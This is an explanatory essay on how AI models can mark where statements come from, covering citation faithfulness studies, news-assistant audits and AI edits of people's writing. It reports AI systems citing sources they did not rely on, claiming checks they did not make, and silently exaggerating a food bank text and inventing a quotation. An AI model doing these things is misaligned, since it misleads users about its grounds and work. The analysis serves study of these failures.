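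The same procedure could help to identify recalled statements. If the model still gives the advice about food after every sentence of both documents is removed, it didn't need them. If the advice disappears, it may still be false, because the method only finds what the model relied on, which could be an outdated leaflet.

### Separate fields and plain words

Inferred statements need a different kind of record, because there is no single passage to link to. An assistant can put the evidence and the conclusion in separate fields:

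| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Evidence from the leaflet | Two 50 mg tablets a day |
| Evidence from the price list | £9 for 20 tablets of 25 mg |
| Conclusion | £27 for 30 days |

Laid out like this, the answer contains a visible mistake. The leaflet and the price list refer to tablets of different strengths. A daily dose of 100 mg takes four of the 25 mg tablets, so 30 days' treatment takes 120 tablets, or six boxes, and costs £54. Two accurate citations after the sentence "Thirty days' treatment will therefore cost £27" would have made the wrong total look better supported than it was. (The rest of this section assumes that the strengths match and £27 is correct.)

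Fields suit a form or a database better than a conversation. *GenProve* (2026) takes a similar approach to ordinary answers, training models to produce detailed provenance as they write instead of attaching coarse citations.

In conversation, the simplest mark is often a few plain words, such as "I infer", "as far as I recall" or "I have not checked this". These suit statements that have no document to link to. But a model can generate them falsely as easily as anything else in the answer, and it may write "I checked this" without having checked. Software that logs searches can at least confirm whether the assistant opened a page.

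### What the developers ask of their models

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec stated, as a rule of thumb, that the assistant should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence the user's behaviour. This duty grew stronger as the assistant's uncertainty and the possible harm from an error increased. The Spec also forbade lies of omission by default, and its definition of them was close to the materiality test for media, since it covered deliberately withholding information that would "materially change" the user's understanding of the truth.

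OpenAI also ranked the possible outcomes, from best to worst:

confident right answer > hedged right answer > no answer > hedged wrong answer > confident wrong answer.

Unnecessary hedges do harm under this ranking, because an assistant that added "I have not checked this" to every sentence would turn its confident right answers into hedged ones, which rank second. The Spec advised leaving out uncertain details that weren't essential. By that standard, the Tarvolin answer shouldn't mention the insurer's refund, since the user asked only about the dose, the cost and the form.

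The Spec preferred conversational wording to percentages. It suggested "I think" when the assistant had a leading guess that could well be wrong, and "If my sources are correct" when the reason for the doubt might matter to the user. Two of its examples show how recalling differs from inventing, using MD5, a method of computing a hash, the kind of short string that Content Credentials use to detect tampering. The hash of the word "hello" appears in many programming tutorials, so a model can recall it, and one approved answer includes the phrase "I recall that it is". A model is unlikely to have memorised the hash of "gremlin", so in the approved answer the assistant says it isn't sure and recommends a dedicated tool. The Spec treated a wrong hash as a violation even when the assistant hedged it with "I believe", and as a worse violation when the assistant gave it without a hedge.

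However, how uncertain a model is about a claim is separate from what supports the claim. A model can have good reason to be confident about a fact it recalled, such as the capital of Australia, and to doubt one it retrieved, such as a price on a page from 2019. A rule that marks only uncertain claims would put a note on the price but not on the capital. Leaving the capital unmarked seems right, since anyone can look it up. The rule works less well for the advice about food, because the user may think it came from the manufacturer, even if the model has good reason to be confident in it.

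OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the version of 29 October 2026 organises the guidance around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of these, honesty and transparency, means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The company also dropped much of its detailed guidance on style. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new text similar to the previous one in philosophy and in practice.

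*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), published on 21 January 2026, sets out Anthropic's norms for Claude. In the web version, Anthropic describes the document as the final authority on its vision for Claude, but warns that Claude's behaviour might not always live up to it. The document covers the general-access models but not all of the specialised ones. According to a third-party summary, also titled *Claude's Constitution*, its aims for honesty are that Claude should be truthful, calibrated, non-deceptive, non-manipulative and free of "epistemic cowardice". Being calibrated means expressing as much confidence as the evidence justifies, which rules out both the unqualified "will" in the sentence about the insurer and an unnecessary caveat on the price. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action.

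Both companies allow statements that nobody expects to be true. In an example from OpenAI's 2025 text, a user wants made-up government statistics for a satirical article, and the assistant supplies an unemployment rate of 2.3% and attributes it to the Ministry of Finance. OpenAI comments that this isn't lying, because the user has no reasonable expectation of truth. Anthropic's constitution has a category of "performative assertions". Mowshowitz writes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* that these include playing devil's advocate or another character.

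The invented name "Dr Helen Marsh" falls outside these exceptions. The user asked what to write on a real form and can reasonably expect words they can use. They may realise that the assistant can't know their doctor's name, or they may assume that it took the name from the prescription. Even someone who asked for an invented detail can forget that it was invented once it is in a draft.

### The same answer with marks

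An assistant could mark every sentence:

> According to the manufacturer's leaflet, the usual adult dose of Tarvolin is two tablets a day. According to the pharmacy's price list, a box of 20 costs £9. I calculate from the dose and price that thirty days' treatment will cost £27. I recall from training, and have not checked, that taking the tablets with food makes nausea less likely. I am guessing, without having seen your policy, that your insurer will refund most of the cost. The claim form could read "Tarvolin, 30 days, prescribed by Dr Helen Marsh", but I made up the doctor's name, so you'll need to replace it.

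Or it could mark only the sentences that would otherwise mislead the user:

> The usual adult dose of Tarvolin is two tablets a day. A box of 20 tablets costs £9. Thirty days' treatment will therefore cost £27. Taking the tablets with food makes nausea less likely, though I have not checked this. I am guessing that your insurer will refund most of the cost. On the claim form, you can write "Tarvolin, 30 days, prescribed by YOUR DOCTOR'S NAME".

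The £27 needs no note here because "therefore" and the two sentences before it already show where it came from. Replacing the false sample name with a visible blank adds no length.

| Version | Words | Reading time at 240 words a minute | Verbal marks | Marks that call for a check or a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 55 | 14 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| Every sentence marked | 100 | 25 seconds | 6 | 3 |
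| Only misleading sentences marked | 65 | 16 seconds | 3 | 3 |

The unmarked answer is the quickest to read but the slowest to use safely, because a careful user has to check all six statements. Full marking nearly doubles the length. The extra eleven seconds matter little for one answer about medicine, but half of the marks require no action from the user. Someone who reads dozens of such answers a week will start to skip all the marks, including the note that the doctor's name is made up. Putting an AI label on every spell-checked article causes the same problem.

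Selective marking has a weakness similar to implied authenticity in media. Once some sentences carry a warning, users will assume the others are well supported. If the assistant includes the note about the insurer but forgets the one about nausea, the advice about food will seem more likely to have come from the leaflet than it did in the unmarked answer. The assistant also has to judge which of its own statements would mislead, and how well assistants do this has to be measured.

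Links can avoid much of this problem. If "two tablets a day" and "£9" link to the exact passages they came from, the selective version gets no longer, and a user who doubts the dose can check it with one click. Every statement then has a link, has a few words of warning, or visibly follows from linked statements, so a sentence with none of these stands out as a probable slip. The EU's two-layer label for media works in a similar way.

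Full marking is still the better choice when somebody will use parts of the answer separately. A pharmacist who copies single sentences into advice for patients needs each sentence to keep its source, and links often disappear when people paste text.

### Sentences with half a source

All these methods work best when each sentence makes one claim. Suppose the assistant had written "Tarvolin costs £9 a box because the manufacturer has cut production", with a link to the price list. The link supports the price but not the cause, which is the more interesting claim and the one a user is likely to repeat.

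OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec covers a similar case, in which a user asks why one company wants to acquire another. It treats both a flat statement of the reason and a reply that it's all just speculation as violations. The approved answer gives the motive that reports suggest, adds another that the company "might" have, and ends with a note that neither company has confirmed anything. This separates what was reported from what the assistant supposes, and the answer is still useful to the user. For Tarvolin, a corrected answer would be "A box costs £9. I don't know why, but a cut in production is one possibility."

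*CiteEval* discusses a sentence that compares two devices for connecting computers, saying that a hub repeats all the traffic it receives, whereas a switch can identify and direct traffic. The sentence ends with one citation, which supports the claim about the hub. The claim about the switch came from the model's training, and no retrieved source supports it. *CiteEval* argues that such a sentence can never earn the top rating, even with the best citation available, because the user can't verify all of it. The citation may do harm, since citations make a statement look credible and users don't always open them.

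Moving the citation to just after "hears" would help somewhat, but a small number in the middle of a sentence is easy to misread. Splitting the sentence in two is clearer, and the sentence about the switch can then have its own note.

Graders don't agree on how to score partly supported sentences. In *Where did you get that?* (2025), a study of sources for summaries, "full support" means that the source sentences support all of a statement's information. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) requires support for only "most" of the information, but it also requires almost identical wording. It defines partial support as support for more than half of the content, yet in its example the passage supports one of a statement's two key points, which is exactly half.

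These differences matter when someone summarises a whole answer with a score. Suppose an answer has ten sentences, and each makes one claim that the cited passage supports and one that it doesn't. Every sentence has a relevant citation, so counting cited sentences gives 100%, while counting supported claims gives 50%. Even 50% is too high if the supported claim in one sentence is the price of some tablets and the unsupported one is that they are safe to take with alcohol, because the score gives both claims equal weight.

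### When the source was less sure than the answer

Suppose the leaflet did mention food, in the sentence "Some patients report less nausea when they take Tarvolin with food, but no trial has tested this." The assistant shortens this to "Taking the tablets with food makes nausea less likely" and links to the correct passage. The user gets a retrieved statement with an accurate citation, but the statement is more certain than what the manufacturer wrote.

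This error is hard to mark on the assistant's sentence because it is something the sentence leaves out. Adding "According to the leaflet" would make things worse by attributing the certainty to the manufacturer. The usual check, which starts from the answer and looks for support in the source, may also miss the problem, because the checker will find a passage about food and nausea and may stop there.

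*Where did you get that?* has its graders judge separately whether anything in the source refutes the statement, and they can answer yes even if they have already judged the statement fully supported. A program can also look for claims in the source that are missing from the answer, as *PaperTrail* does when it shows omissions. But a short answer leaves out nearly everything in a 12-page leaflet, so a complete list of omissions would be far longer than the answer. The omissions worth showing are those that qualify a claim the answer kept, such as "some patients", "in adults under 65" or "no trial has tested this".

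It is easier for the assistant to keep the doubt in the first place. "Some patients find that food reduces the nausea, though no trial has tested this" is five words longer than the confident version, and it tells the user that the doubt is the manufacturer's. "I have not checked this" would be false here, because the assistant did check and found a tentative claim.

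## How accurate an assistant's marks are

In the marked Tarvolin answer, the dose could link to the manufacturer's leaflet, and the words "I have not checked this" followed the advice about food. Such marks must usually be right to help users. Researchers have mostly tested the links, and have far less often tested verbal marks such as "I recall" or "I am guessing".

### Precision, recall and faithfulness

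*Citation precision* is the share of an answer's citations that support the statements they accompany. *Citation recall* is the share of statements needing a source that have a supporting citation. Suppose an answer makes ten statements that need a source. Six have one citation each, and five of those citations support their statements. Precision is 5/6, or 83%, and recall is 5/10, or 50%. An assistant that cites only its safest statements will have high precision but low recall.

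*Citation faithfulness* means that the model used the source it cites. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, set three conditions for it. The model must have retrieved the document, the document must support the statement, and the document must have had a causal effect on what the model wrote. In their example, a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document that says so. The citation is correct, but the model also learned this in training, so it may have answered from memory and then picked a document that agreed. They call this *post-rationalization*. The resulting statement looks identical to a retrieved one.

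Precision and recall can both be perfect in that case because they only compare the finished answer with the documents, and the answer doesn't record what the model relied on.

A Tarvolin user who opens the leaflet and finds the dose there has what they need, however the model arrived at it. But if the manufacturer halves the dose next month, a model that reads the leaflet will change its answer, while a model that recalls the dose may still write "two tablets" and link to a leaflet that recommends one. Good precision this month would not have predicted that error. Faithfulness also matters to everyone who doesn't open the link, since they take it as a sign that the assistant consulted the leaflet.

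### Moving a citation with four words

The newest test of faithfulness, in Khan and Bhuyan's *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026), alters the documents a model is given. They gave a model a question and five passages and had it end every sentence with one citation. They then copied four consecutive words from one of the model's sentences onto the end of a passage that the sentence had not cited, and asked the question again. The original source was still among the five, so a model that relied on that source's meaning had no reason to cite a different one.

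In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited the television episode.

On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the citation moved to the doctored passage for 145 of 1,123 sentences, or 13%. On a fourth set, based on other web pages, it moved for 25 of 864, or 2.9%. The web answers were longer, so the researchers can't tell whether the kind of text or the length explains the difference. The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. Much larger assistants may behave differently.

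They also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. This training did not make the citations measurably more faithful. Of 12 comparisons with the original model, only one showed a statistically reliable difference, with the agent three percentage points worse. The experiment could probably have detected a change of seven points, so it doesn't rule out a small improvement. It also prevented the agents from running their own searches, which they had been trained to do. Still, the result is unsurprising, because the reward for a correct answer is the same whichever passage the agent cites.

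Khan and Bhuyan describe roughly one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions as unfaithful, which is a stronger claim than their test supports. The doctored passage contains some of the answer's words, so a model told to use only the passages might cite it because it followed that instruction poorly. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this but did not check by hand how often it happened. A citation that does not move to the doctored passage may also be unfaithful, since the model may have recalled Ledger's name and then matched it to the better passage. The test does show that a model can choose a citation by matching words instead of meaning.

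An earlier version of this experiment gave much higher figures. In 2024 Wallat and colleagues found that Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters, cited the doctored passage in 57% of cases when the passage was relevant but previously uncited, and in 12% when it was random. They also reported 55% for passages that the answer already cited for something else. Khan and Bhuyan's repetition shows that this last figure needs a control. There, the model cited such passages 79% to 90% of the time after the tampering, but it had cited all of them beforehand, so the high rate doesn't show that the added words had any effect.

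### Citations in research reports

Research agents search the web many times and combine the results into a long report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, August 2026) evaluates three of the highest-ranked open-source systems on 20 research questions. Among sentences that needed a source, the share with a citation that adequately supported them (citation recall) was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

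Not all of those sentences were false. These systems divide the work among several agents, which pass notes to an "orchestrator" that writes the final report, and the researchers traced each error to the agent that introduced it. In AI-Q, about 31% of the errors were hallucinations, sentences that the agent's own material did not support. The others were citation errors, in which an agent had used a note without a source, left out the citation or given only some of the sources needed. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the ID numbers of internal notes, which readers can't use. In TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model, 95% of the errors were hallucinations, often a precise statistic attached to a page that didn't contain it.

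If a link doesn't support a sentence, the reader can't tell whether the assistant lost track of a genuine source or made the statement up and marked it as retrieved.

Handling several documents at once seems to cause many of the mistakes. AI-Q's extracts from single documents were wrong only 3.8% of the time, but 70.8% of the sampled sentences from its "researcher" agent, which combined documents, contained a mistake. Hirsch and colleagues then added one instruction for the orchestrator not to use information without citations. Over 50 questions, recall rose from 64.5% to 69.6% and precision from 87.6% to 91.0%. The recall figures each have a standard error of more than three points, so chance may account for some of the gain. An AI model did the judging, and its judgments exactly matched people's on 76% of 50 test sentences.

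In a larger audit, *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) compared 14 models on 130 research questions. They checked whether each link opened, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the statement's facts. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Link opened | Page on topic | Page supported the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
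| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

More than half of GPT-5.4's citations failed the fact check, but a user would have to read the cited pages to find this out. A user who only clicked a few links and glanced at the headlines would conclude that the citations were excellent.

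The audit dates from May 2026, and newer models have since replaced the ones in the table. They may well cite better, but the table is no reason to assume so, since Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2.

More searching also made the citations less accurate. When GPT-5.4 could use its tools only twice, 78.6% of its citations passed the fact check, compared with 16.7% when it could use them up to 150 times. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell less, from 80.0% to 57.9%. Nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages. A longer list of sources can therefore indicate weaker support, although most people would probably assume the opposite.

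The exact percentages may be off. If a citation came at the end of a passage, the researchers' software applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, whether or not it was meant for them. The researchers also gave their AI judge only the first 5,000 characters of each page when it assessed relevance. If they used the same limit when checking facts, the judge would have missed anything further down a long page. Other researchers have reported much higher scores. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that the benchmark from which Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions had found citation accuracy of 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. Both the models and the rules for pairing claims with sources and judging them were different. The gap between working links and supported facts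 is probably more reliable than any single score.

### Answers about the news

Shorter answers to everyday questions have similar problems. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions, on subjects such as voter ID and asylum support, to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were reliable, and that no chatbot repeated the central misinformation on the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated facts as current, or gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. They also attributed claims to sources inconsistently.

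*Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes a similar pattern in three other audits, in which chatbots could get facts right but still fail on context and judgement.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) with the BBC, is one of the largest international studies of AI assistants' answers about news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries reviewed answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to DW, one of the broadcasters, the journalists did not know which assistant had written each answer. The main results cover 2,709 answers to 30 shared questions, from May and June 2025.

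The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by inaccuracies at 20% and missing context at 14%. The assistants were about equally accurate, but Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% for both Copilot and Perplexity. An assistant's accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of its citations.

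The Finnish broadcaster Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for citations that make an answer look well researched but don't support it. For example, Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT for a question about renaming the Gulf of Mexico. It referred to only three of them in the answer, and the others included articles on first-class train seats and a mumps outbreak. In another answer, Perplexity found no report on a Georgian broadcaster's site that Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. It made the unsound inference that he hadn't, and presented this as the broadcaster's own statement with the words "according to".

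The reviewers had an interest in the outcome, because their employers compete with AI assistants for readers. The questions also began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which EBU suggests may have prompted Gemini to write phrases such as "according to Radio France" without a matching link. Such phrases could be less common in ordinary use.

The BBC had done a similar study six months earlier, and the BBC's share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in that study to 37% in the later one. But the first study used paid versions of some assistants and the second used free ones, so the comparison shows only a rough direction. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 figures.

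### What a model can report about its own grounds

Verbal marks depend on a model being able to estimate how well supported its statements are. If a model is calibrated, about 90 of every 100 statements it marks "90% sure" are true. Good marks must also help the user tell which statements are more likely to be false. Suppose 32 of the 40 statements in an answer are true. A model that marked every one "80% sure" would be perfectly calibrated, but the user could not tell which eight to doubt.

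News assistants seldom admit that they don't know. In the EBU study, they refused to answer 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%. EBU also cites the rating company NewsGuard, which found that chatbots failed to answer 31% of its questions in August 2024 and none a year later. Refusals are a crude measure of confidence because an assistant can answer and still express doubt, but several broadcasters complained that the assistants rarely did so.

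OpenAI researchers, whose explanation the EBU study quotes, attribute this to training and tests that reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or a blank, a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, and an honest "I don't know" is worth nothing. If a wrong answer instead costs *c* points, guessing pays only when the probability *p* of being right satisfies

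p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c / (1 + c).

A model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure when the penalty for a wrong answer is one point, and more than 75% sure when the penalty is three. The penalty should presumably be higher for a question about the dose of a medicine than for one about the name of a footballer.

Instructions can make a model more likely to reply that it doesn't know. Khan and Bhuyan told theirs to reply "I don't know" if the passages didn't contain the answer, and the original model did so for 17% to 37% of the questions, depending on the set. They did not test how many of those refusals were justified.

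A citation written along with an answer is one way a model reports where a statement came from. Wallat and colleagues class such citations as "self-explanations", alongside the step-by-step reasoning that many models write before answering. Earlier research they review found that models depend heavily on that reasoning in some tasks but add it after settling on an answer in others. The experiments with doctored passages suggest that citations vary in the same way. Wallat and colleagues argue that a faithful model answering from memory should cite itself or leave out the citation.

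Some of the false reports in the EBU study were much simpler. Perplexity told the Portuguese broadcaster RTP that RTP's site had nothing on why people hate Tesla, although the site had articles on the subject. ChatGPT and Perplexity told Norway's NRK that they couldn't use its material and then listed links to it. A log of the pages the software opened would have exposed these errors, because they were about the assistants' searches, not the models' memory.

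The study's reviewers seem to have judged one of their examples of over-confidence too harshly. When asked whether Türkiye is in the EU, Gemini added that the answer was too widely known to need a link to the Dutch broadcaster NOS. The reviewers' complaint is fair, because the user had asked for NOS sources where possible. But the remark made clear that the answer was not based on an NOS article, which is more honest than attaching an irrelevant one.

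Researchers can also try to identify recalled words without relying on the model's own account, by using a *probe*, a small classifier applied to the numbers inside a model as it produces each word. If those numbers differ depending on whether the model is drawing on a passage or on memory, a probe could flag recalled words as they appear. Wallat and colleagues recommend studying these internal states because their test assumes that adding something irrelevant to the documents doesn't change how the model reaches its answer.

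A probe has to be trained on examples with known origins, which are hard to collect. Examples sorted into true and false statements wouldn't be enough, because a recalled statement is often true and a retrieved one can be false. A probe trained on them might help with hallucinations but would leave the advice about nausea unmarked if it were correct. Outsiders also can't run a probe on a closed commercial model unless its developer gives them access to the model's internal numbers.

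### What users do with marks

Even an accurate link helps only the people who open it. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. This self-reported figure doesn't show how many links they open or how carefully they read. If it is roughly right, three in four users would never discover that a link leads to an irrelevant page.

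Another survey, which Reeves described in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*, linked trust in AI answers to the news brands they cite. This is reasonable if the citations are accurate, but if they aren't, a well-known name could make an unsupported statement more persuasive. The publisher could also lose trust. In BBC research that EBU cites, 42% of UK adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors.

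To find out whether wrong citations raise trust, researchers would have to show people the same statement with a correct link, an irrelevant link or no link. A survey of general attitudes can't separate the effects of these. It also can't show whether noticing errors leads people to distrust chatbots or the reverse. Either explanation would fit the results in YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding*, where 21% of people who often encountered hallucinations gave chatbots at least six out of ten for trust, compared with 35% of those who seldom or never did.

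The one in nine people in YouGov's title use AI to look up facts every day and say they have never seen it hallucinate. Most of them have probably missed a hallucination. If only 1% of answers contained one, someone who asked one question a day would have about a 3% chance of going a year without a hallucination (0.99 to the power of 365).

Words of doubt may be easy to miss too. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* describes research by the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, on why people follow wrong advice from automated systems. They overlook signs of error, or they think the system's judgement is better than their own. The ODI's research director, Elena Simperl, still wants language models in public services to be open about uncertainty. That can help despite these habits if the warning is specific enough to act on.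 The Tarvolin user can learn what to check from "I haven't seen your policy", but not from a note under every answer that the assistant "can make mistakes".

Checking also has to be quick, because few people will read 19 web pages to confirm one paragraph. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should link each key claim to specific evidence, show contradictions instead of smoothing them over, and keep the effort of verification low.

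### When a marker misses some errors

Suppose an assistant writes an answer with 40 statements, eight of which are unsupported. It flags six statements as doubtful, and five of those six are unsupported.

| | Unsupported | Supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Unflagged | 3 | 31 | 34 |
| Total | 8 | 32 | 40 |

A statement chosen at random from all 40 has a 20% chance of being unsupported (8/40). For an unflagged statement, the chance is about 9% (3/34). The flags are therefore informative, even though they miss three of the eight unsupported statements.

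The marks are especially useful for deciding what to check. A user with time to check ten statements would find an average of two of the eight unsupported ones by choosing at random, but about 5.4 by checking the six flagged statements and four of the others.

The flags can do harm if the user stops checking the unflagged statements, which can seem more reliable beside flagged ones, just as an unlabelled photograph can seem more authentic beside a labelled summary. Suppose that without flags the user accepts 30% of the statements unchecked and looks up the rest. They accept 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 unsupported statements on average. With flags, they check every flagged statement but fewer of the others. If they accept 80% of the unflagged statements unchecked, they still accept 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 unsupported ones, so the flags save time without reducing errors. If they accept all the unflagged statements,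 they accept three unsupported ones, more than they did without the flags.

In general, a user who acts on every flag is worse off only if the rate at which they accept statements without checking them rises by a factor of more than 8/3 (about 2.7). That can't happen to anyone who already accepted more than 37.5% of the statements unchecked, because the rate can't exceed 100%. Flags are therefore most likely to harm careful users, who the surveys suggest are a minority.

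The increase in trust may be much smaller than that. In the experiment with labelled social media images, belief in false claims beside unlabelled photographs rose by only about three percentage points. If flags in text had a similar effect, the gain from them would easily outweigh the increase in trust. But a warning inside an answer may not work like a label on a stranger's post.

The balance also depends on which errors the assistant misses. Suppose it flags five minor errors, such as a wrong opening time or a misspelled street, but misses three serious ones, such as an unsafe dose. If each flagged error would do 1 unit of harm and each missed error 10, the flags reduce the total possible harm from 35 units to 30. But if a user accepted 60% of statements before the flags and 70% of unflagged statements after them, the expected harm would stay at 21 units, so a modest rise in trust would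 cancel the whole benefit.

An assistant's flags are less reassuring when more of the answer is unsupported. If 16 of the 40 statements were unsupported and the assistant caught the same proportion of them, it would miss six. About 20% of the unflagged statements would then be unsupported, roughly the same share as in the whole first answer.

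## When an assistant edits or extends a person's work

An assistant can also add unsupported statements to text that appears under someone else's name. When a person asks for help with something they wrote, the assistant should tell them what it changed. That person may in turn need to tell the public what AI supplied, and they can only disclose what they know.

Suppose the manager of a food bank writes three sentences for its website and asks an assistant to tidy them up:

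> About 40 families came in March. Some told us they had skipped meals. We may need a second van.

The assistant returns a "polished version" without further comment:

> More than 40 families came to us in March, and many had skipped meals. We now need a second van. "I don't know what we'd have done without you," one mother said.

The manager likes it and posts it with the note "AI corrected the grammar". The manager believes the note, but it is false.

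| Original | Edited version | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| About 40 families | More than 40 families | An estimate became a minimum |
| Some told us they had skipped meals | Many had skipped meals | The number grew, and what families said became a fact |
| We may need a second van | We now need a second van | A possibility became a need |
| (Nothing) | The mother's remark | The assistant invented a quotation |

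If the assistant had listed these changes, the manager could have undone them, and the note would have been true. Without a list or a comparison of the two versions, the manager could honestly write only "AI edited this and I don't know what it changed", which few organisations would publish. The EU's exception for edited text also depends on human review, which is harder when the reviewer doesn't know which claims are new.

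### How much models change without being asked

Models change a lot even when the instructions are narrower than *tidy this up*. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared people's revisions of their own essays with revisions of the same essays by GPT-5 mini, which was given feedback from human experts. The researchers converted each version into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and plotted the results. People's revisions moved the essays short distances in various directions. The model's revisions moved them further, mostly in the same direction, into an area of the plot that had contained no human essays. This happened even when the model was told to make minimal edits.

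Embeddings also pick up some differences in style, so the distances don't show how many claims the model altered. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured damage to content more directly, using pairs of edits in which the second should undo the first. In one task, a model splits a non-profit's accounts into separate files by type of expense. A fresh session then merges the files into one, in date order. The result should match the original accounts, so any difference in content is an error.

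The researchers chained ten of these pairs together, making 20 edits, and ran the test on 310 sets of documents from 52 fields. The score after *k* edits is

RS@k = sim(original, document after k edits),

where a program written for each field compares the content and gives 1 for a perfect match. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg costs nothing, while changing it to 800 g costs a lot.

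After two edits, the three best of the 19 models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) scored between 94% and 97%. After 20 edits, they scored between 71% and 81%, a loss of about a quarter on average. The errors were few but severe, so someone skimming the document could easily miss them. The main exception was Python code, which 17 of the 19 models edited almost without loss.

The tasks involved heavy restructuring, so these figures don't mean that a quarter of the words in an ordinary edited letter are wrong. Newer models may well do better. The researchers also tested four of the models with file-editing tools, and those models did slightly worse with the tools than without them, but the researchers had built only a basic set. The test scored only the documents, not anything the models might have told a user about their edits, so it doesn't show how many of the errors a model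 would have reported.

### What a good change report contains

A list of changes that the assistant writes from its own account is generated text, and it can be incomplete. If an assistant reports each change of meaning with a probability of 90%, and there are five such changes, the chance that its list includes all five is

0.9⁵ = 59%.

Software can do better by comparing the two versions, as word processors do with tracked changes. The comparison includes every difference, whether or not the assistant noticed it. But it gives a moved comma the same prominence as a missing "may", and a manager who faces 300 marks in a long report will probably click "accept all". The assistant is therefore more useful for sorting the changes than for finding them. For the food bank, it could put a short message above the text:

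> I changed the wording throughout. Three edits also changed your meaning: "about 40" became "more than 40", "some" became "many", and "may need" became "need". I left a gap where a quotation could go.

It would be better still not to strengthen the claims, since a request to tidy a text doesn't include permission to exaggerate. But some edits can't avoid changing the meaning. If the manager asks for half the length, the assistant has to cut something, and a clean copy won't show what it cut. The assistant should then mention any qualification it removed, such as a note that the 40 families included some who came twice.

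New claims need different treatment from changes in wording. If the manager asks for another paragraph about the food bank's work, the assistant may need facts it doesn't have. It can write "In April, NUMBER families came back" and "QUOTATION FROM A PARENT, WITH PERMISSION". These placeholders are visibly unfinished, whereas readers could mistake an invented "47 families" or an invented quotation from a mother for fact. A publishing system can also search for words in capitals and hold the page back until someone replaces them.

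The warning should come before the edited text or beside the relevant sentence, because people tend to copy the text without the rest of the reply. An assistant asked only to fix a comma hardly needs to report the change.

Some instructions already require assistants to admit gaps in their work. *AI Coding Assistants*, in the current Linux kernel documentation, tells an AI assistant that fixes a bug to state explicitly if it couldn't build or test the fix. It explains that maintainers, who review and accept changes, waste too much time on unverified reports.

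### Crediting AI in code

Programmers have gone further than most writers in recording AI's part in their work, because their tools already keep a detailed history. Git, the most widely used of these tools, saves each set of changes as a "commit" with an author and a message. Its "blame" command shows which commit last changed each line. But as Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) notes, blame can't show whether a person, an AI or both made the change.

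The simplest remedy is a note in the commit message. The Linux kernel project adopted one in 2026. Under the first version of its documentation on AI assistants, contributors were to add a line with the tool and the model, for example `Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus`. Corbet (2026), a kernel developer who handles documentation changes, recalled two reasons for naming the model. Developers could find the affected commits if a court ruling on copyright went against a particular model, or if the model tended to introduce a certain kind of security flaw. He wouldn't predict whether either use would ever matter.

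In July another developer, Christian Brauner, proposed shortening the line to `Assisted-by: LLM`, arguing that model names gave companies free advertising and added little useful information. The Linux kernel documentation later adopted this form. The shorter tag had much the same fault as the label "AI-assisted". Hildenbrand (2026), a maintainer, wrote that he couldn't tell from the tag how the contributor had used AI, or from its absence whether they had used AI at all. Someone in the discussion also asked how much help should trigger the tag, since a patch that a model wrote in one attempt differs from one that the contributor also reviewed carefully.

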